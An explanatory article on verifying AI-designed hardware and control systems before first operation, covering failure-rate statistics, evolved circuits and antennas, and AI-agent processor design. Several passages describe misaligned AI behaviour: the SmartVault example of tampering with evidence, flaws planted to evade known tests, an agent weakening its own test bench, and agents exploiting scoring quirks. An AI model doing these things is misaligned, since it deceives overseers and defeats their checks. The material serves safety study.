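# Checking AI-designed physical systems for hidden flaws before first operation

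## What can be known about a system before it first runs

Engineers check processors, factory control programs and aircraft parts before they enter service, and for most products the last check is a trial run. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now design all of these. A person may receive a drawing, program or finished device from an AI system that knows more about the subject than any available reviewer, and must then decide whether to put it into operation. If a failed first run could kill people or destroy something irreplaceable, that decision has to rest on evidence available before the run.

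Designers of aircraft controls and nuclear reactors faced this problem decades ago, and much of the relevant mathematics comes from their work. The balance of effort has since changed. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of AI-written programs for physical equipment, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) observe that such programs are becoming easier to write, while reliable evidence about their behaviour is still hard to obtain.

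### Basic terms

Suppose an AI system writes the control program for a heated chemical tank. The specification states precisely what the system must and must not do. For example, it might require the relief valve to open within one second whenever the pressure passes 8 bar. Verification means checking that the system meets its specification. To verify the valve requirement, engineers feed the program a reading above 8 bar and time the valve. Validation means checking that the specification, or a model used in place of the real system, fits the real need and the real world. That includes checking whether this tank, with these welds and this liquid, can hold 8 bar. NASA's *Product Validation*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering handbook, says verification shows that "the product was done right" and validation that "the right product was done". Systems sometimes pass verification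 and fail validation, and the chapter discusses what to do then.

A trusted reference is something the checkers assume is correct and compare the product against, such as the calibrated gauge that gives the tank's true pressure. Chip designers often use a simple software model of the processor, which they call a golden model. A hidden flaw is a defect that a system's checks miss and that appears only in operation. For example, the valve might open on time in every test but stay shut if the pressure rises while the sensor is recalibrating. First operation is the first time the complete system runs with its real energy, materials or surroundings, which is when many hidden flaws can first appear.

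A design can pass a correctly performed check and still contain a flaw. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) distinguishes the soundness of a checking tool from the fidelity of the rules it applies. A tool may correctly decide whether a design satisfies a formal rule, even though the rule leaves out part of what the engineers wanted.

### Three origins of a hidden flaw

The simplest origin of a hidden flaw is a mistake. In 1994 Intel had to replace millions of Pentium processors because their division circuit returned wrong answers for certain pairs of numbers. Reddi and Tschand, in *The Trust Problem*, put the cost at $475 million and trace the fault to rare cases in a lookup table that the usual measures of test coverage gave nobody a reason to examine. Testing a sample of inputs is unlikely to catch such a mistake, because few inputs trigger it. Testing every possible state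 isn't feasible either. Reddi and Tschand estimate that even a simple processor has about 2<sup>10,000</sup> internal states, and that testing a billion per second since the universe began would have covered roughly 2<sup>88</sup>. A mathematical proof that covers all inputs can catch such a mistake, and so can a comparison with a correct reference if it happens to include the bad cases. Neither helps if the specification or the reference contains the same mistake.

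Other flaws come from unforeseen interactions between parts that each work as intended. Meltdown and Spectre, two weaknesses that affected billions of processors, arose from speculative execution, the practice of starting on instructions before the processor knows whether it will need them. The timing of that work leaked information across boundaries meant to keep it private. Reddi and Tschand stress that the hardware did exactly what its designers had specified. Verification of every kind, including proof, can miss such an interaction because the behaviour doesn't violate the specification. Checks of individual parts miss it too. Tests of the assembled system in realistic surroundings are more likely to find it, as are reviewers who look for harmful outcomes instead of departures from the specification.

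The third origin is a deliberate act by a person with access to the design, a supplier, or an AI system with aims that its users do not share. Engineers call such a change to a chip a hardware trojan. Unlike a mistake, a deliberate flaw may be the work of someone who knows the test plan, in which case passing familiar tests is much weaker evidence that the flaw is absent. Reviews that rely on the designer's own explanations, and comparisons with a reference that the designer supplied, are weaker for the same reason. Checks are more reliable when they use things the designer could not influence, such as a specification that other people wrote or a direct measurement of the finished object, though they still cover only the properties that somebody thought to check.

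A reviewer who finds a defect often cannot tell whether it was accidental or deliberate. A wrong number in a table, for example, looks the same either way. Judging whether the designer is trustworthy is therefore not enough to decide whether to switch the system on. The person making that decision also has to ask what the checks would have caught in each case.

### Obstacles to a full-scale trial

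For many products, engineers can settle most of these worries by running a full-scale trial, but some trials are themselves hazardous. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, mention the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor, which acts only after something else has gone wrong. To test it fully, the operators would have to create the emergency. They can approach full power in stages during commissioning, a planned series of tests, but these stages stop well short of an accident.

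Other trials are safe but come too late to change what was built. A chip manufacturer cannot patch a circuit after fabrication, as Reddi and Tschand point out, so the company has already paid to make the chip when it runs the first physical test. A developer may also be able to afford one trial of a large machine but not a thousand. Some conditions occur only in service, such as ten years of corrosion or a storm on the day a sensor fails.

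Li and colleagues note that engineers can use a model of the equipment where physical trials are not permitted. They can run as many trials on the model as their computers allow. These trials are informative only to the extent that the model behaves like the equipment, and validating the model may require some of the physical measurements it was meant to avoid.

### How much a run without failures can establish

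Suppose a system fails with some fixed probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

After *n* trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For 100 trials, the exact limit is 2.95% and the approximation gives 3%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the formula for *n* above 30 to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero.

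The same rule applies to hours of operation. Running for 3,000 hours without a failure supports the claim that a system fails no more than about once per 1,000 hours. Supporting a claim of one failure per billion hours would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need about 340 years.

Littlewood and Strigini cite one failure per billion hours as the required limit for catastrophic failure conditions in civil transport aircraft. They defend it as reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year life has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure.

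Two papers published in 1993 examine what this means for computer-controlled systems. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, considers a system whose allowed probability of failure during a ten-hour flight is one in a billion. Its mean time to failure is about 10<sup>10</sup> hours. A laboratory testing one copy should expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure, or 114 years if it tests 10,000 copies at once. Butler and Finelli add that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

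They then tried the obvious alternatives. One is to repair faults as they are found, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. They had data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its programmers removed six bugs. At ten inputs a second, the flight requirement was a failure probability per input below 3 in 10<sup>15</sup>. According to the fitted curve, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet it, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing (the match with the figure above is a coincidence). Littlewood and Strigini explain that the curve flattens because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the rest show up ever more slowly. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults produced an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution. Every repair may also introduce a new fault,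 and only another long run without failures can show that it did not.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is roughly one system failure in 100 million hours, even though each version needed only moderate testing. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculated, the chance of failure in an hour could lie anywhere between zero and about one in a hundred. No feasible experiment could determine the actual figure. If simultaneous failures happen once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will most likely show none. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already run 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous errors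 than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this is partly because some inputs are harder than others, and separate teams go wrong on the same ones.

Butler and Finelli worked out one exception, which they set aside as irrelevant to flight control. A system that receives one input a day, and that a test rig can exercise in a tenth of a second per input, would need about 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target. That is feasible, but few machines that control a physical process in real time receive inputs so rarely.

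Littlewood and Strigini considered what an observer should believe about a system that has run without failure. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for time *t*<sub>0</sub> without failing has probability *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*) of running for a further time *t* without failing. When *t* equals *t*<sub>0</sub> this is one half, so a system must run for a billion hours without failing before the observer can give even odds that it will run for another billion.

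An observer who already has strong grounds for confidence starts from a better position. But they found that someone who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, and will test for only a thousand, must already have roughly that confidence before the test begins. A designer's record is one possible source of it. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer began with no opinion, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes give 92%. A hundred give 99%, which still leaves about a 1% chance of failure, far above one in a billion. Even this assumes that the next job resembles the earlier ones. That assumption can easily fail for an AI designer, because a new version of the model is in effect a new designer. Tan makes a related point about statistical acceptance of AI output, that a guarantee holds only for the generator configuration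 on which the engineers calibrated it.

Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) described practitioners who thought it pointless to attach probabilities to design faults at all, and others who cited the impossibility of proof as a reason to go on certifying aircraft software by good practice alone. They replied that both groups still had to show that their preferred practices make accidents rare enough, which requires an argument about probability. They also explained that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence, and that they had never proposed a fixed number, despite a common misreading. Faster computers had already raised the limit by making it practical to run huge numbers of simulated tests. With such tests, the remaining doubt is about the simulator and the program that decides whether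 each answer was right.

Butler and Finelli called the situation "a terrible bind", in which one must either relax the requirement or give up on demonstrating it by experiment. The more practical way out is to design the system so that no single complex program has to be so reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for the British nuclear industry under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, and separate protection had to provide the remaining reliability. By the 3/*n* rule, 30,000 failure-free demands would support that figure, which is a feasible number to run in a test laboratory.

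### Trials that do not resemble service

This arithmetic is valid only if the test cases are statistically representative of the inputs the system will receive in operation. Littlewood and Strigini state this condition and add that a reliability figure from one environment does not apply to another.

Suppose the chemical tank's pressure sensor recalibrates itself for one minute a day, and the valve program fails only during that minute. If the test bench uses a simulated sensor that never recalibrates, no amount of testing will reveal the flaw. The 3/*n* limit will still be small after enough hours, but it will apply only to the failure rate on the bench. If the simulated sensor does recalibrate once a day, as in the plant, the limit is valid for the overall failure rate. But 3,000 hours of testing then include only about two hours of recalibration, and two hours without a failure cannot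 rule out a rate of one failure per hour during recalibration. If the plant later installs a sensor that recalibrates constantly, the earlier result gives almost no assurance that the valve program will work.

More varied testing improves the odds of meeting the rare condition that triggers an accidental flaw. But someone who plants a flaw may choose its trigger because tests would not include it, and then a longer run of passed tests does not make the flaw any less likely.

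The rule also assumes that someone notices each failure, which is not guaranteed with physical equipment. Li and colleagues report that the best of thirteen automatic judges of robot handling tasks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. Missing half of all failures at random doubles the number of trials required, but if a judge always misses a particular kind of failure, the trials provide no evidence about how often that kind occurs.

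### What AI systems design in late 2026

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which supply much of the world's chip-design software, all offer AI agents that carry out design tasks, though older tools still check the agents' work (Downing, 2026, *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*). OpenAI (2026) used its own models to speed up parts of the design of its Jalapeño chip. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that a startup's agents had designed a complete processor architecture, which had so far run only in tests before manufacture. Other agents write programs for robots, laboratories and industrial controllers. Results are uneven. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six agents on taking chips from specification to physical layout. Of the final designs, 25.0% of the digital ones and 35.2% of the analog ones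 met the requirements, and many of the failures involved interactions between design stages.

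## A thought experiment about a vault designed by an AI

A person who cannot follow an AI system's design can still judge the design by its results, provided that nothing distorts the evidence of those results. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) devised an example in which that evidence might be distorted. They wrote it at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and they call the example a simplified caricature of a difficulty they expect from more capable systems.

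### The SmartVault

An owner keeps a diamond in a building full of sensors and actuators (motors, locks and other devices that act on the room). Together these devices can stop a very skilled thief, but the owner does not know how to operate them, so an AI system does this while the owner watches the diamond through a camera.

The system takes the current camera picture and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record during those actions. People rate how good the predicted videos look, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches many sequences and carries out the one with the best predicted rating. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, but people can still rate the resulting video.

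A sequence of actions could let the thief take the diamond but leave a convincing fake on the pedestal, or make the camera keep showing the diamond after it is gone. The predicted video would look the same as one in which the diamond is safe, so it would get the same rating. This can happen even if the system has no wish to deceive anyone, because nothing in the search favours sequences that keep the diamond safe over ones that only make it look safe.

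The risk grows as the task gets harder. Suppose that against a clumsy thief, 1,000 sequences keep the diamond safe and 10 only make it look safe. If the search picks at random among the sequences that look good, it picks a bad one about 1% of the time. Against an expert thief, perhaps only 5 sequences keep the diamond safe, while the same 10 still fool the camera, so the search picks a bad one two times in three. The owner would get no warning of this from a long record of success against clumsy thieves.

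Christiano and colleagues approve of adding independent sensors, such as cameras that watch other cameras, but do not want to depend on them. A sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all, and an owner who has to keep adding sensors to guard against the vault's own AI system is in an unstable position.

In the earlier example of the chemical tank, the gauge showed the true pressure no matter how bad the control program was. In the vault, the actuators can affect the camera, so the system being checked can alter the owner's evidence. The owner does not understand the system well enough to know when this has happened, and watching the video more carefully does not help if the true and false videos are identical.

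### Asking the system what happened

The system itself must contain the missing information in some form, because it has to account for the tampering to predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered training an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. They would train it on simple situations, the only ones for which people can supply reliable answers, and hope that its answers remained truthful in complicated ones.

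Two different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" reports what the system has computed in terms people understand. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. In simple situations the person is right and both reporters give the same answers, so scores on those situations can't distinguish them. They disagree only when the tampering would fool a person, which is when the owner needs the answer. If the people who supply the training answers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator even scores better, because it reproduces those mistakes.

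Better training examples help up to a point. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the true answers. Such examples would expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates the best-informed observer possible. That reporter would still miss tampering that relied on physics nobody knows. AI assistants might teach people the physics, but training those assistants could take far more computation than training the vault's system did.

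Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to each method of this kind that they tried. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited outside ideas for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), described the problem as unsolved in the worst case and added that worst-case situations may or may not come up in practice. ARC wanted a method that works in every case, so one imaginable failure was enough to reject a proposal. The vault example therefore shows how a check can fail but doesn't estimate how often real checks fail.

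### Whether people can check what they could not make

The owner would not have to rely on the camera if someone could examine the sequence of actions beforehand and see what it would do. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that nobody can do this for a sufficiently powerful plan. He was writing about AI systems able to kill everyone on Earth, but the reasoning also applies on a smaller scale. A plan that people could not have made draws on knowledge they lack. They would need that knowledge to foresee all the plan's results, so they cannot tell from reading it whether the results will be good. Yudkowsky compares them to people in the thirteenth century with the design of an air conditioner. They could study all of it and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine uses physical laws they have not discovered.

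The premise about missing knowledge is always true in a weak sense, since people did not know that this particular plan would work. But whether it works may be easy to confirm. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product, which is practically impossible, although checking a proposed answer takes a split second. Similarly, an AI-designed wiring layout may obey rules every chip designer knows, even though no designer would have had time to find it. The premise is a serious obstacle only when the design depends on effects that its reviewers have never heard of.

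Yudkowsky's other premise concerns foreseeing *all* the results by *reading*. People in the thirteenth century could switch the air conditioner on and feel the cold air without knowing why it was cold, but they would have no reason to ask whether the refrigerant was poisonous. A trial can therefore replace understanding for results that somebody thinks to measure, if the trial is safe. Yudkowsky replies that a trial of the most dangerous systems is not safe, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

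Paul Christiano, one of the vault's inventors, replied within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He called Yudkowsky's view of checking probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He accepted that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but argued that people can learn from experiments and failures before it.

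Christiano states most of these disagreements without argument, so readers have to test the claim about checking against their own experience. The claim is most convincing for finished products, since a customer can time a graphics processor on real work without being able to design one. It is less obvious for a design on paper, though a language model may help the reviewer. Jan Leike, in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, points out that people are poor at finding bugs in code but much better at judging whether a bug flagged by a language model is real. That helps only if the reviewing model finds the bug, and it may make the same errors as the model that produced the design.

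Christiano's optimism is consistent with the vault thought experiment. His reply to Yudkowsky is about what usually happens in research, while he says the research behind the vault focuses on cases where almost every factor goes wrong.

### Questions that nobody asks

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, doubts that checking is usually as easy as Christiano thinks. Engineers mostly work by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) collects cases in which people cannot see what goes wrong. In one, an imaginary AI system designs a cheap fusion generator for the home. The generator works exactly as advertised and its owner shares the plans, but the design is also easy to turn into a bomb. The AI system would have confirmed this if anyone had asked. In the terms used earlier, the generator passes verification and fails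 validation, because the specification did not require the design to be safe from misuse.

Leaded petrol is Wentworth's historical case. It made engines run more smoothly, and laboratory tests of the fuel could not reveal the harm lead did to people over decades. In another case, a medieval lord's enemy is making gunpowder by a process that looks like a strange ceremony. One AI adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord lacks the background to judge between them, even if they debate. The lord could follow the recipe to find out, but Wentworth thinks it unwise to mix explosives on the instructions of an adviser who may be hostile. This example is weaker than the petrol, because the lord could settle the argument fairly safely by lighting a thimbleful of powder from a distance. Such a trial is possible only when the danger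 also appears on a small scale.

Wentworth later traced much of the disagreement with Christiano to this question. In *my ai model delta compared to christiano*, Wentworth (2024) claims that close study of almost any household object, such as a chair or a refrigerator, would show flaws that its buyer had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. For instance, a badly placed screen can cause a sore neck hours later, and the user may not connect the two. One reader replied that learning more about popular products had mostly revealed good features. Wentworth agreed that the claim could be tested, though doing so would take considerable resources, but neither offered a survey.

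Other readers objected that "easier than making" does not mean "easy", and both sides could be right. A buyer may find it hard to judge a chair but much harder to build a better one. If a design takes a thousand years of expert work to make and ten to check, checking is a hundred times easier, but a reviewer with one week still can't do it.

Wentworth answered that a single property is enough to cause trouble if safety depends on it and nobody can easily check it. A rough calculation supports this. If a machine has 50 properties that all have to be right, and reviewers have an independent 98% chance of judging each one correctly, the chance that they judge all 50 correctly is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%. So even if Christiano's claim holds for nearly every property of a machine, that may not be enough to justify switching it on.

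Making a program can be easier than checking it. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops. In practice, a customer doesn't have to judge every program and can reject any whose behaviour is unclear, then ask for a simpler one or one with a machine-checkable proof. Rejecting unclear designs is also useful for AI-designed machinery, though it doesn't protect against a design that only looks clear.

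### A circuit that depended on unconnected cells

Engineers have already built things that they did not understand. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit, first presented in 1996, produced by a genetic algorithm. A genetic algorithm is a search program that scores a population of candidate designs, then forms the next generation by recombining the better ones and making random changes. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, ran his on a chip of small logic cells that a user can reconfigure by loading new settings.

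The circuit had to output a steady 5 volts for one of two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, and 0 volts for the other. The algorithm could use 100 cells in one corner of the chip, without a clock or any outside component to measure time. Each cell responded in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones, and many people thought the task impossible. Thompson's equipment tested each of the 50 candidates in a generation on the real chip for about five seconds. No candidate in the first generation showed any ability to distinguish the tones. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit switched cleanly between the two voltages.

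Thompson then investigated which cells mattered. Only about half of the cells and wires had a connected path to the output. A program held cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that did no harm. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed, some of which had no connected path to the output. Holding one of these constant greatly worsened the circuit's performance, although no other cell used its result. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

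A reviewer with the wiring diagram would have called those cells useless. The diagram is a reliable guide to ordinary chips because their designers follow certain rules, such as using a clock to keep signals in step. The algorithm followed no such rules and kept whatever raised the score. Even a simple search program can therefore produce effects outside the reviewer's knowledge, so Yudkowsky's worry about them is realistic.

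The circuit was also harder to test than it looked. For some cells in one corner, holding a single cell constant did too little harm for the automatic test to detect, but holding them all constant had a clear effect. Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for minutes at a time to catch the rare faults.

The circuit also worked reliably only under a narrow range of conditions. During the search the chip stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output was no longer steady. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Thompson planned to run later searches on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, but warned that nobody could test the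 circuits under every combination of conditions.

Engineers who know how a circuit keeps time also know what might disturb it, and can test for that. Thompson didn't know how the circuit kept time, so although he could still measure whether it worked, he had less basis for choosing which conditions to test.

### An antenna that NASA could measure

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission (ST5) launched three satellites, each about half a metre across, to study how the Sun affects the Earth's magnetic surroundings. Linden, Hornby and colleagues (2006) used evolutionary search, the family of methods that includes Thompson's algorithm, to design an antenna for the satellites. The result was an irregularly bent wire, and it is no easier to tell from its shape why it works than it is with Thompson's circuit.

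The requirements for the antenna fitted in one paragraph. It had to send and receive at two stated frequencies, reflect little of the signal back into its cable, weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide. It also had to reach a minimum signal strength in every compass direction at angles between 40 and 80 degrees from the vertical. The search program scored candidates in a simulator. Engineers then built the chosen antenna and measured it at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves. It met the requirements, and the satellites carrying it launched on 22 March 2006.

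The measurements also showed that the evolved antennas were more efficient than the conventional ones. Each satellite carried two antennas, so they were tested in pairs on a mock-up. Two that a contractor had designed by conventional methods reached 38% efficiency, and two evolved ones reached 93%.

An earlier evolved antenna had met the original requirements and was already in flight-qualification testing when NASA changed the orbit. The new orbit required a usable signal straight up as well, and that antenna's four symmetrical arms gave none in that direction. Its measurements were still correct, but the original requirements no longer fitted the mission. Within a month, Linden and colleagues had evolved and built a prototype with a single arm.

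People can safely use a design they do not understand if they can measure everything about it that matters. They came close with the ST5 antenna. The satellite depended on only a few of the antenna's properties, and, unlike the camera in the vault, the instruments in the test chamber were beyond the influence of the design they were checking. An antenna of this kind has no memory, so its response to a signal does not depend on what it received earlier. Its signal strength changes smoothly with direction, and taking readings every 5 degrees, from straight up to the horizon and all the way round, requires 1,368 readings for each frequency. A processor has memory, so its response to an instruction can depend on its internal state, and it has far too many possible states to test.

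## A processor designed by an AI agent

Chip designers can check a new processor by running ordinary programs on a simulation of its circuit and comparing the results with those of a golden model. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (March 2026) described an AI agent that built a complete processor and checked it this way. The agent, also called Design Conductor, belongs to their startup, Verkor. It worked for 12 hours from a 219-word brief.

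### From the brief to a layout

The agent's brief was to design a small processor, VerCore, that follows RISC-V. RISC-V is an open instruction set, a published list of the instructions a processor must carry out and what each one does. VerCore had to handle the basic 32-bit instructions and multiplication, average at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, and aim for a clock rate of 1.6 GHz. The agent also had to compare VerCore with Spike, an existing program that simulates a RISC-V processor.

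The agent first wrote a design proposal, which set out what each part of the processor would do in each clock cycle. A second instance of the agent then reviewed it. For the multiplier, this reviewer traced seven situations by hand, such as a multiplication followed immediately by an addition that needs the result. It approved the design "with minor concerns", although it listed two major ones.

The agent then wrote the circuit description in Verilog, a language that other software can translate into logic gates. For each module, it also wrote a test bench, a program that feeds inputs to the simulated circuit and checks the outputs. Once every module passed, the agent joined them and ran whole programs on the combined design, comparing its behavior with Spike's along the way.

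It then worked on timing. A signal has to get through the logic between two storage elements before the next tick of the clock, so the slowest path limits the clock rate. The agent read the timing reports from standard design software, rewrote the slow parts, and took several versions to a layout, the drawing of every shape on every layer of the chip. VerCore had reached 1.48 GHz, a little short of the target, when Krishna and colleagues stopped the run.

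They found that the brief had to be very precise. Without the limit on cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a significantly slower processor. Comparing results with Spike would not have revealed the slowdown, because Spike shows what an instruction should do, not how long a particular circuit should take to execute it.

### A jump that did not clear the pipeline

VerCore uses a pipeline, which lets it work on up to five instructions at once, each at a different stage of completion. While it carries out one instruction, it fetches the ones that come next in memory. If that instruction turns out to be a jump to another part of the program, the processor has to discard the ones it fetched by mistake.

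An early version of VerCore ran an instruction that a jump should have skipped. In one test program, a jump at address 2008 led to address 2020 (both in hexadecimal), but VerCore also ran the instruction at 200c. Where Spike stored the value 3224 in register 2, one of the processor's 32 small storage slots, VerCore stored 300c in register 5. The agent wrote a short script to find the first disagreement, worked back through the recorded signals to the jump, and found the logic that needed repair.

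The comparison caught the error even though nobody had suspected the pipeline. Spike finishes each instruction before it starts the next, so it has no pipeline and could not have contained the same mistake. Because the test bench compared individual register writes, the error showed up close to its cause. If the agent had checked only the program's final answer, it might have had to search thousands of instructions for the error, or might have missed it because the wrong value didn't change the answer.

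The method can reveal an error only if a test program triggers it. The agent's programs included MD5, which computes a short fingerprint of a file, and CoreMark, a standard speed test. A fault that needs an unusual sequence of instructions will stay hidden if no program contains that sequence. The comparison would also have missed Meltdown and Spectre, because it does not cover timing.

### Who wrote the tests

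The agent wrote the proposal, the review, the circuit and the test benches. If it had misunderstood an instruction, it could easily have made the same mistake in both a module and its test. The agent did not write Spike or the RISC-V manuals, so the comparison with Spike is much better evidence than the module tests or the review.

Even in that comparison, the agent wrote the test bench that ran VerCore alongside Spike and defined what counted as a disagreement. The agent's debugging script, for example, ignores writes to register 0. That is correct because register 0 always holds zero in RISC-V, but a similar exclusion made wrongly in the test bench could hide a real fault. An independent check of VerCore could start with a new test bench.

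In *ChipOmni*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) had an agent of the same name write test benches for 156 small circuits, using GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. On a single attempt, 98% of the test benches compiled, but only 56% accepted a correct circuit. About 50% agreed with a trusted test bench about circuits containing deliberate faults. Newer models probably do better, but the gap between 98% and 50% shows that a test bench that runs may still judge circuits incorrectly.

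In November 2026 the same agent turned a written specification into a layout for a RISC-V processor with memory and several peripherals. It again had to write its own test bench, and Wang and colleagues do not mention an outside simulator such as Spike. When the processor's input and output pins kept giving unexpected values, the agent changed the start-up program, the processor and the test bench. The test bench may well have been wrong, but an agent that can edit both the circuit and the test can also make them agree by weakening the test.

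In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) at Berkeley had agents improve BOOM, an existing RISC-V processor. The researchers ran the tests in a separate environment that the agents could neither see into nor alter, because agents in earlier work had exploited quirks in the programs that scored them.

### Simulation, reprogrammable chips and silicon

VerCore existed only as a simulation and a drawing when Tom's Hardware reported on it in spring 2026. Verkor calls the processor Linux-capable and told reporters that it runs a variant of uClinux, a version of Linux for simple processors, but it had done so only in simulation.

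The layout relies on ASAP7, a set of design rules and electrical data that imitates a 7-nanometre manufacturing process. Engineers at Arizona State University developed ASAP7 with ARM Research, according to TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*. Because ASAP7 is an academic model that no factory uses, the clock speed of 1.48 GHz is a prediction for a manufacturing process that does not exist.

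The Berkeley work gives an idea of how far off such a prediction can be. The agents shortened the slowest signal path in BOOM by 21%, as calculated with public data for an older process. When Cui and colleagues repeated the calculation for a commercial 16-nanometre process, the path was about 14% longer than in the original processor. The agents could not have optimised for the commercial process because its data are confidential.

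ChipOmni's processor went through fuller layout checks. Seven rounds of wiring reduced violations of the manufacturing rules from 82,385 to zero, and another program confirmed that the layout matched the circuit. These checks catch errors in the layout, but a layout that accurately reproduces a faulty multiplier also passes them. Wang and colleagues have not had the chip manufactured and say that it still needs testing in silicon.

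A cheaper way to run a design on real hardware is to load it onto a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), the kind of reconfigurable chip that Thompson used. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) supervised agents that wrote a series of processors. In simulated tests, they checked every completed instruction against a Python model of the instruction set, but they do not state whether a person or an agent wrote the model. They then measured selected versions on an FPGA. Running the CoreMark benchmark 8,000 times took 24.5 minutes on the FPGA, including the time to prepare it, compared with 3.9 hours in simulation.

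The longer runs exposed a fault that a short test had missed. One version was faster than its predecessor over 10 repetitions of CoreMark but needed about 10% more clock cycles over 8,000 repetitions. At repetition 238 it entered a slower state and stayed there. The processor contains a predictor that predicts whether a read from memory must wait for earlier writes. The predictor began to make one read wait, and waiting prevented the events that would have corrected the prediction. This fault only slowed the processor, but a fault that corrupts data could also depend on the processor's accumulated history.

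Cui and colleagues went much further and ran 30 trillion instructions on FPGAs. One computer simulating such a circuit in software, at roughly a thousand instructions per second, would have needed about 950 years to run them.

Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, is the only one of these designs that exists as finished silicon. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom announced it in June 2026 and said it had taken nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the layout goes to the factory. The figure depends on where the count begins. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report of a conference talk, counts the nine months from the first circuit description and dates the original concept to late 2024. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who visited OpenAI's laboratories, count about 16 months from the first hiring.

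Human engineers led the project, while OpenAI's models explored possible implementations, shortened the cycle of design and verification, and improved the arithmetic circuits. In June, samples were running language models in the laboratory at the intended speed and power. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how engineers had verified the design before manufacture. Running a large language model exercises most of such a chip, but a rare small arithmetic error might not visibly change the text, so testers would need to compare the chip's numerical results with reference values. Inspectors also have to examine the finished chips to check that the factory made exactly what the engineers designed.

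### A multiplier with 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs

Faster hardware helps less than one might expect. VerCore's multiplier takes two 32-bit numbers. Each can have 2<sup>32</sup> values, so there are 2<sup>64</sup> possible pairs, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>. At a billion pairs per second, testing them all would take

2<sup>64</sup> ÷ 10<sup>9</sup> ≈ 1.8 × 10<sup>10</sup> seconds ≈ 585 years.

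A company with 585 such test machines could finish in a year. But testing a multiplier that takes two 64-bit numbers would take one machine about 10<sup>22</sup> years, and no feasible number of machines would be enough. If each of the 30 trillion instructions in the Berkeley test had multiplied a different pair of 32-bit numbers, the test would have covered only about one pair in 600,000.

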